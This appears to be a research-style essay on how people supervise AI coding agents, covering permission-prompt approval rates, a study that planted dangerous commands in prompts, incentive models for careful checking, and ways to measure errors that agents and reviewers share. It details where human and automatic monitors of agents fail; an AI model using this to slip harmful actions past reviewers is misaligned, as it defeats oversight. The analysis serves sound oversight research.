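Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its requests for permission. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% when it described how it built the automatic alternative to these requests, and 97% in August 2026. But users rejected 39% of plans. Judging a plan involves questions about what the user wants, so the user often knows something relevant that the agent doesn't. When the request is to run a single command, the user mostly has to judge whether it is safe.

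People also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's February 2026 figures, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving anything in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving each step to watching for problems. That seems plausible, though people still using the product after 750 sessions may have been different from the start. Watching works better for mistakes that can be undone. A user who sees the agent editing the wrong file can stop it and undo the edit, but may be too late if it is deleting the wrong folder.

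We can't tell from a high approval rate whether people read the requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, including 30 it should not have made, and three reviewers each approve 970.

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and is always right | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses whatever looks unfamiliar | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 1 | 29 | 3% |

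The approval rate is 97% in every row, so we can tell these reviewers apart only if we know which requests were bad. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests but refused 90.3% of the overeager actions they created to test it.

### Approving without reading

A person who approves everything ends up with the same answers as the agent. If the agent is right on 95 of 100 cases, both are right on those 95 and wrong on the other five, so phi is 1 and the catch rate is zero. The false override rate is also zero, so asking interrupts the person without changing any decisions. A "don't ask again" setting gives the same decisions without the interruption.

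Many reviewers read some requests and approve the rest without reading them. Suppose the earlier developer, who is 90% accurate and whose errors are independent of the agent's, does the same.

| Share of proposals read | Approval rate | Share of decisions that are right | Catch rate | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 93% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 98.6% | 94.5% | 9% | 0.86 |
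| 0% | 100% | 95% | 0% | 1 |

The developer's decisions become more accurate as they read less, because each time they approve without reading, they accept the judgment of an agent that is right more often than they are. A company that ranked its reviewers by the accuracy of their decisions would rank the one who reads nothing highest. This is a good reason to measure directly what share of the agent's errors each reviewer catches.

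The developer's own judgement is independent of the agent's in every row, so a phi close to 1 in an approval log may only mean that the developer read very little.

### A test with planted dangerous commands

Before making automatic checks the default, Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

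Ordinary Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts. The testers refused dangerous commands at roughly four or five times that rate, so some of them must have been reading the prompts. This comparison is only rough because the two groups are different.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have grown tired or learned that the prompts were harmless. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often, which would exaggerate the effect.

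We can use Anthropic's counts to see what a person would add if the agent asked only about commands that had passed the automatic check. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of them (5%). They refused 137 of the 937 that the check blocked (15%). The correlation (phi) between the testers' misses and the check's misses is only about 0.09. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands instead of six. The main problem was that the testers missed most of the dangerous commands, so making their errors more independent would have helped much less than getting them to read the commands.

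The test may understate how careful people are with their own work. The testers were using an environment the company had set up for the study, so a deleted file would not have harmed them. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous and unrelated to the session, while an agent's real mistake may look much more reasonable. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was introducing the automatic check to replace these prompts.

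Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This agrees with the experiment, but the users chose which mode to use and may have given the agent different work in each.

### Why rare errors make careful checking expensive

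A reviewer can reasonably skip checking a request that is almost certainly fine. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school modeled what this means for an employer. In their model, an AI makes a proposal and a worker decides how much effort to put into checking it. The employer can't see that effort and pays the worker for accurate results. As the AI improves, the pay needed to keep the worker checking rises sharply. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

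A simple example shows why. Suppose checking a proposal costs the worker effort worth $2 and catches 80% of the AI's errors, while not checking catches none. The employer pays a bonus for each correct result. Checking raises the chance of a correct result by 0.8 × the AI's error rate, so the worker will check only if:

bonus × 0.8 × AI's error rate ≥ $2

The bonus must be at least $50 if the error rate is 5%, $250 if it is 1%, and $2,500 if it is 0.1%. The employer would have to pay the bonus on almost every proposal, because almost every result is correct whether or not the worker checks.

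Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, and workers care only about their average pay and effort, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1 ÷ the error rate. They also prove that pay must grow without limit, though perhaps more slowly, under any other rule that bases pay only on which results are correct. Employers can avoid this by rewarding something else, such as catching errors that the employers planted.

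Both results assume that pay can't be negative. In the example, a $2,500 fine for each missed error would also get the worker to check when the error rate is 0.1%. The employer would rarely have to collect the fine, but few people would take a job on those terms.

When errors are rare enough, checking isn't worthwhile for the employer either. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of a financial brief that takes 27 minutes to check in full, where an error that gets through loses the employer 10 hours. Checking every brief saves time only if more than 4.5% of them contain an error. If 6% do, each 27-minute check saves 36 minutes on average. The contracting problem arises in cases like this, where the employer gains from a check but the reviewer has little reason to do it, because the reviewer spends the 27 minutes and wouldn't lose the 10 hours.

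The model therefore fits an employee who reviews an agent's work for a company better than a developer who uses an agent on their own project. The developer would suffer from a missed error and has a reason to read carefully when the stakes are high, but they usually aren't. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions through its public interface are irreversible, so approving many of the others unread may be sensible.

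Some evidence suggests that people do respond this way. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment, gave some recruiters better AI recommendations about job applicants than it gave other recruiters. The recruiters with the better AI were less accurate. Those with the weaker AI spent longer on each résumé and were less likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident.

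### What this means for asking more often

An agent that asks more often usually adds cases where it is less doubtful. A smaller share of the proposals it asks about is then wrong, so the person has less reason to check any of them. Asking about an extra case can therefore lead the person to catch fewer of the errors in the cases the agent was already asking about.

In the earlier example, the agent is wrong on 40 of the 100 cases it flags. A developer who reads those proposals carefully might catch 90% of the errors, or 36. If the agent instead asked about all 1,000 of its cases, the developer would have ten times as many proposals to read, and only 50 of them, or 5%, would be wrong. To catch more than 36 of those errors, the developer would need to keep the catch rate above 72%. Among Anthropic's testers, the catch rate fell by more than two thirds over a long session.

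This supports asking selectively, provided that the agent's doubts match its errors. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, draws a similar lesson from Bastani and Cachon's work. It recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can focus their checking where it is likely to fail.

An employer can also change who makes the decision. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled an organisation that wants a person to work to learn which choice is best. In the model, the organisation is more likely to give that person the authority to decide, and it invests less in making the AI reliable. This is another reason for an agent to hand over a decision without a proposal, since the person must then produce an answer rather than approve one.

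Questions about private facts have the same advantage. A user can't answer "on your computer or on the server?" by clicking "approve". They may still answer carelessly, but they can't simply repeat the agent's guess.

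## Ways to reduce or detect shared errors

An agent sometimes needs a person's judgement rather than a fact that only they know. The person may then make the same mistake as the agent because they rely on the same evidence, find the same cases hard or are swayed by the agent's proposal. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing about the others.

### Getting the person's answer first

Asking for the person's answer before showing the agent's proposal prevents only the errors that seeing the proposal would cause.

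Results from Shi and colleagues give a rough idea of how many more AI errors people miss when they see the AI's suggestions. They asked people and AI models 3,957 safety-related questions. On the questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong, the most common answer among three unaided people was right 36.7% of the time. When people saw three answers suggested by Sonnet, this fell to 20.6%. On the questions Sonnet got right, seeing the suggestions raised people's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points.

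For every 1,000 questions, people who saw the suggestions corrected about 56 fewer of Sonnet's errors, but they also made 48 fewer mistakes on questions that Sonnet had answered correctly. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, and that figure alone would not show the drop in corrected errors.

Offering several answers instead of one did not prevent this. Shi and colleagues shuffled the suggestions and hid Sonnet's confidence in each. But on a lie-detection test, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time.

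Shi and colleagues propose asking for the person's judgement first, though they did not test this. They also cite a fact-checking study in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. An agent could likewise send a developer its search results without its conclusion. That would not help if the search had missed the billing program and the developer looked no further.

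The main drawback of having people answer before they see the AI's answer is that they tend to stick to their own, even when the AI is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct first answer, people kept their answer 80% of the time. When the AI correctly contradicted a wrong one, they switched only 34% of the time. This tendency is mostly useful before an irreversible deletion, but it is a problem when both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the agent is more accurate than the person.

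### Asking someone who knows different things

If the agent and the developer rely on the same outdated inventory, asking a second developer who also relies on it adds little. An accountant who handles the quarterly bills may know less about software but is more likely to know that something still reads the billing tables.

The accountant will probably be less accurate overall. Suppose an outsider is 80% accurate with a phi of 0.1, and the agent is wrong on 5% of all cases, as in the earlier comparison of four developers. The outsider catches 63% of the agent's errors, compared with 51% for the developer who is 90% accurate and has a phi of 0.3. On 100 flagged cases, 40 of them agent errors, the outsider removes 25 errors and adds about 11, while the developer removes about 20 and adds about 5. If the reply is final, the developer is slightly better, with a net reduction of 15.5 errors against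 13.6. If the agent can check objections before acting on them, the outsider is the better choice.

It is hard to know in advance whose errors will differ. Guo and colleagues use hypothetical error correlations of 0.8 for two radiologists who trained at the same institution and 0.4 for two with complementary expertise. Shi and colleagues measured error correlations (phi) of 0.41 between people and AI models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. If a system could always pick the right answer when either party had it, pairing a person with one of the models would give 78% to 79% accuracy, compared with 75% for pairing the two models.

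Differences in background can also reduce shared errors less than they appear to. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared pairs of AI models from the same family, such as two Llama models, with pairs from different families. They trained simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families.

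About half of these shared errors would have occurred even if the readers had erred independently. Two readers who are each wrong fairly often will sometimes be wrong together by chance, and only greater accuracy reduces those coincidences. An agent choosing whom to ask should therefore consider any available record of shared errors, not only job titles or training.

### Training the AI on what people get wrong

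Developers can also change which mistakes the AI makes. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) trained a model together with the rule that decides when it asks a person. The training minimised the combined system's errors plus a penalty for asking, whereas the usual approach at the time was to make the model as accurate as possible by itself and then work out when it should ask. With joint training, the model's mistakes count for less on cases where the system is likely to consult a person, so training focuses on the cases the model will have to decide alone.

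They tested this on images of galaxies labelled by volunteers and on tissue slides that pathologists had checked for cancer under time pressure. For the galaxies, joint training reduced the combined loss by 39% on average with a very simple model and by about 9% with larger ones. For the slides, the average reductions were under 5% and under 2%, respectively. A model with little capacity can't learn everything, so it benefits most from training that prioritizes what it learns. The benefit on the slides grew in some comparisons when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm.

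More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the slides. A model trained in the usual way was wrong on 29% of that group. The jointly trained model made no errors there, but it made more errors in a group where the pathologists were almost always right. The overall loss fell by only 2%. The dataset had 127 slides, so the difficult group had about 13, and the improvement there may come from as few as four.

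A system trained this way depends on the people it was trained with. If a different pathologist takes over, or if, to save money, the system stops asking, the errors that people were supposed to catch will go undetected.

A person who sees the AI's answers may also lose trust in it if it often disagrees with them. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who ignores the AI when they feel confident. When unsure, this person follows the AI as often as it has agreed with them on the cases where they were confident. If the AI agreed with a developer on 60% of those cases, the developer would follow it on only 60% of the cases where they were unsure.

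One paper proposes using two AI models. One is designed to imitate the person's judgement where the person is likely to be confident, and the other to be accurate elsewhere. In a test based on real people's accuracy and confidence in classifying images, combined accuracy was up to 9% higher than with a standard AI. The test relied on the paper's model of how people respond to advice, so it does not show that real people would respond this way.

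The method is also dangerous for agents. When a developer is confident and wrong, an AI trained to agree with them will confirm the mistake. This agreement earns trust by creating shared errors, so an approval based on it is worth very little.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Another approach has a person and an AI answer independently and brings in a second person only when they disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a simple version for yes-or-no questions in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. The system accepts the answer if the first person and the AI agree, and otherwise the second person decides.

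Let h be the accuracy of each person and m the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all errors are independent. The final answer is right in three situations:

- the first person and the AI are both right, with probability h × m
- the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability h × (1 − m) × h
- the first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability (1 − h) × m × h

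Adding these gives:

accuracy of the tree = h² + 2 × h × m × (1 − h)

The system always consults one person, and it consults a second when the first disagrees with the AI:

people consulted per case = 1 + h × (1 − m) + m × (1 − h)

A three-person vote that stops as soon as two people agree works the same way, with a person in the AI's place. The vote's accuracy is h² + 2 × h² × (1 − h). The tree's accuracy is higher by 2 × h × (1 − h) × (m − h), so the tree is better whenever the AI is more accurate than a typical person. The vote consults 2 + 2 × h × (1 − h) people per case, which is more than the tree consults when people and the AI are right more often than not.

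The next table applies this to 1,000 cases with a 95% accurate agent and 90% accurate developers. In the correlated-errors column, each developer's errors have a phi of 0.3 with the agent's, and the developers' errors are otherwise unrelated to each other.

| Who decides | Errors if independent | Errors if correlated | Human answers needed if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 50 | 50 | 0 |
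| One developer | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Vote of three developers | 28 | 41 | 2,180 |
| Confirmation tree | 19 | 43 | 1,140 |

With independent errors, the tree makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the agent and needs about half as many human answers as the vote. When errors are correlated, the tree loses most of its advantage over the agent. The first developer repeats about 25 of the agent's 50 errors, and the system accepts those answers without consulting anyone else. The second developer then sides with the agent on about 12 of the remaining 25.

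When the first person and the AI make the same error on a yes-or-no question, their agreement looks the same as agreement on a correct answer. Even a second person with the expertise to spot the error can't help, because the case never reaches them.

Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing datasets by combining answers that people and AI systems had already given separately.

| Dataset | Cases | People | Gain over a three-person vote, in percentage points |
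|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, ordinary images | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| Forecasts from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| Forecasts from ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the vote. But in all six datasets, the AI alone was more accurate than the tree. If errors were independent, the tree would beat the AI whenever the AI's accuracy, m, is below h² ÷ (h² + (1 − h)²), where h is each person's accuracy. That threshold is 84% for people who are 70% accurate and 94% for people who are 80% accurate. Either the two people's errors overlapped too much, or the AI was too much more accurate than they were.

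The tree departs from the AI's answer only when both people reject it. Since the tree was less accurate than the AI in every dataset, two people who both rejected the AI's answer must have been wrong more often than right. The tree is therefore a good replacement for a panel of people where rules require a human decision, but these results don't support adding it to an AI that is already allowed to decide.

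Berger and colleagues chose the AI's cut-off for answering "yes" to suit the tree, but the results barely changed when they chose it on one part of the data and tested it on another. The adjustable cut-off can also be useful, because if an agent answers "don't delete" unless it is almost certain, deletion will usually require both people's approval.

*Beyond AI advice* compared the tree with showing people the AI's answer on ten datasets. The tree did better on every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 overall, but it required consulting a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Most of the improvement came from cases where the AI was right. The second person sided with a correct AI in 71% of disagreements, while people who saw the AI's advice switched to its correct answer in only 34%.

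The tree kept answers independent, which raised overall accuracy but lowered the share of AI errors that people caught. When the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 points worse than advice, because the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. Many of those cases were probably hard for everyone. The AI was right 77% of the time, so by these figures advice would be the better choice if missing an AI error were more than about 2.9 times as bad as wrongly overruling the AI.

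### Measuring the overlap with an audit

To choose among these remedies, a company needs to know how many errors its agent and its people share. Records of disagreement are not enough, because they leave out the errors on which both agree. Suppose an agent and a developer separately answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 100. Someone investigates and finds that the agent was wrong on 30 of these and the developer on 70. If both were also wrong on five of the 900 questions on which they agreed, the developer catches 30 of the agent's 35 errors, or 86%. If both were wrong on 70 of the 900, the list of disagreements would be the same, but the developer would catch only 30 of the agent's 100 errors, or 30%.

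The most direct way to detect shared errors is to pick cases at random and establish the right answers, including for cases where everybody agreed. This takes a lot of work because we can estimate the catch rate only from cases the agent got wrong. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, checking 500 cases turns up about 25 errors, which is enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% only to within about 20 percentage points either way.

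| Cases the auditor samples from | Checks needed for ±20 points | Checks needed for ±10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases, agent wrong on 40% | 63 | 250 |
| All cases, agent wrong on 5% | 500 | 2,000 |
| All cases, agent wrong on 1% | 2,500 | 10,000 |

Flagged cases take much less work to audit, and they are the right ones to study when deciding whether asking helps. But they leave out confident mistakes, such as those caused by a trusted but outdated inventory. An auditor can sample flagged cases more heavily and still estimate the overall rate if every case has a known chance of selection and the calculation adjusts for it.

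*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random audits with known probabilities because an AI judge's error rates can depend on the kind of work it examines, so a rate measured on one agent may not apply to another. Similarly, the share of errors a developer catches may change after the company replaces its agent.

Auditors make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if we treat fallible human labels as the truth, we measure agreement with the labeller instead of correctness. Suppose a developer catches 12 of an agent's 25 errors, and an auditor using the same old inventory overlooks 8 of the other 13. The audited catch rate will be 71% (12 of 17), but the true rate is 48% (12 of 25). A record of which programs have opened the folders would be a better check.

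### Planting errors

An auditor can get a larger sample by planting mistakes and counting how many people catch, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Four hundred planted errors would narrow the uncertainty to about 5 percentage points, and nobody would have to investigate which answers were right. However, people would spend time reviewing fake proposals, and the auditor has to make sure that an approved fake can do no harm.

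The result applies to real errors only if the planted ones are similar. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) examined a set of buggy programs used to test AI code reviewers and found that 277 of the 528 distinct buggy versions failed to compile, mostly because of faulty indentation. Success on those would be little evidence that a reviewer can spot a mistake in a program that runs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes earlier research on AI code critics that used both planted and naturally occurring bugs, which at least lets researchers compare the two.

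Planted errors are particularly bad at measuring shared blind spots, because whoever plants an error has to know that it is one. In the earlier example, the inventory is wrong about three of 100 folders, and both the agent and the developer trust it. A tester who also trusts the inventory will plant errors only among the other 97 folders. The developer will catch about 93% of those planted errors, compared with 37% of the agent's real errors.

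Testers can partly avoid this by reusing real mistakes that were discovered only after they caused trouble, but the test will still leave out mistakes that nobody ever discovered. A high catch rate on planted errors is therefore only weakly reassuring. If the planted errors were easy to spot, a low catch rate is a clear warning.

### Estimating what nobody found

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Software engineers adopted this method, called capture-recapture, in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

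Suppose an agent and a developer separately search a program for faults. The agent finds 40, the developer finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The developer has found 24 of the agent's 40 faults, or 60%. If the developer finds 60% of all faults, then the 30 on the developer's list are 60% of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together they have found 46 faults (40 + 30 − 24), so about four remain. A common correction for small numbers gives a total of 49.8 faults.

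The calculation assumes that the developer is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the agent found it. This is in doubt because some faults may be hard for both to find. If so, the faults the agent found are easier than average, and the developer's 60% success rate on them is too optimistic an estimate for the faults the agent missed.

Suppose the program has 60 faults and the two lists are the same as before. Phi between the agent's and the developer's misses is then about 0.28, similar to the correlation between physicians and language models in the study of written medical cases. The formula still gives a total of 50 faults, which would leave four unfound, but 14 are actually unfound.

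The estimate can also be too high. If the developer looks for security faults and the agent looks for calculation errors, their lists may have only 12 faults in common, and the estimate rises to 100. But positive correlation seems more common. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. El Emam and Laitenberger noted that researchers had done little to evaluate the method with only two inspectors, which is the case with an agent and one developer.

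A bad estimate can look precise. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied the method to several incomplete records of an AI agent's actions. When simulated losses were independent, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true number of actions about 95% of the time. Theodoro then made the logs a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the remaining record could not show. The intervals were barely wider, but they contained the true number only 19% of the time.

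Adding a different kind of record helped much more than adding another similar one. In 277 live test runs, Theodoro simultaneously shut down the components that forwarded two sets of logs, so both sets lost data together. With those logs alone, the interval contained the true count in 10 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state raised this to 269. (Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data.) For an agent and a developer, the equivalent would be to add a list of faults from users or automated tests, rather than from a second developer on the same team.

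When errors are likely to be positively correlated, a capture-recapture estimate is best treated as a rough minimum for the number of remaining faults. A high estimate, such as 30, is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one, such as four, doesn't justify stopping because the true number may be higher.

### Shared errors that contradictions reveal

Gorbett and colleagues studied how much shared error one can prove without knowing the right answers. Their method uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about the false one, so two models that each accept both must have made the same mistake.

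Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them, a shared error rate of 10%. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim, so their contradictions show a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its answers are consistent and don't reveal the shared error.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the same answers can raise this minimum without further assumptions. Swapping which claim in a pair is true would turn a shared mistake into a shared correct answer without changing the models' responses. The highest shared error rate consistent with the answers is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which is usually too high to be useful.

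The researchers tested 15 models on five datasets, four of which had suitable pairs. On three of those four, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that typically 8% to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false, depending on the dataset. The contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false. The proportion they reveal also tends to fall as models become more consistent, because a consistent model can be wrong without contradicting itself.

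The contradictions don't identify the other shared errors, but low confidence can help find them. When Gorbett and colleagues ranked the jointly accepted claims by how unsure the less confident classifier was, about 23% of the most uncertain tenth were false, compared with 10% of all such claims. An auditor with limited time could start with agreed cases on which either party was hesitant. This finds more errors per check, but a random sample is still needed to estimate how common they are.

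Gorbett and colleagues studied pairs of models, and the method may reveal less when one party is a person who remembers their previous answer. The method would also miss the mistake about the storage folder. If asked, the agent and the developer would both say that the folder is safe to delete and that no program still reads it. These answers are consistent because they come from the same old inventory, and only a source outside it, such as a record of which programs have opened the folder, would show that they are wrong.
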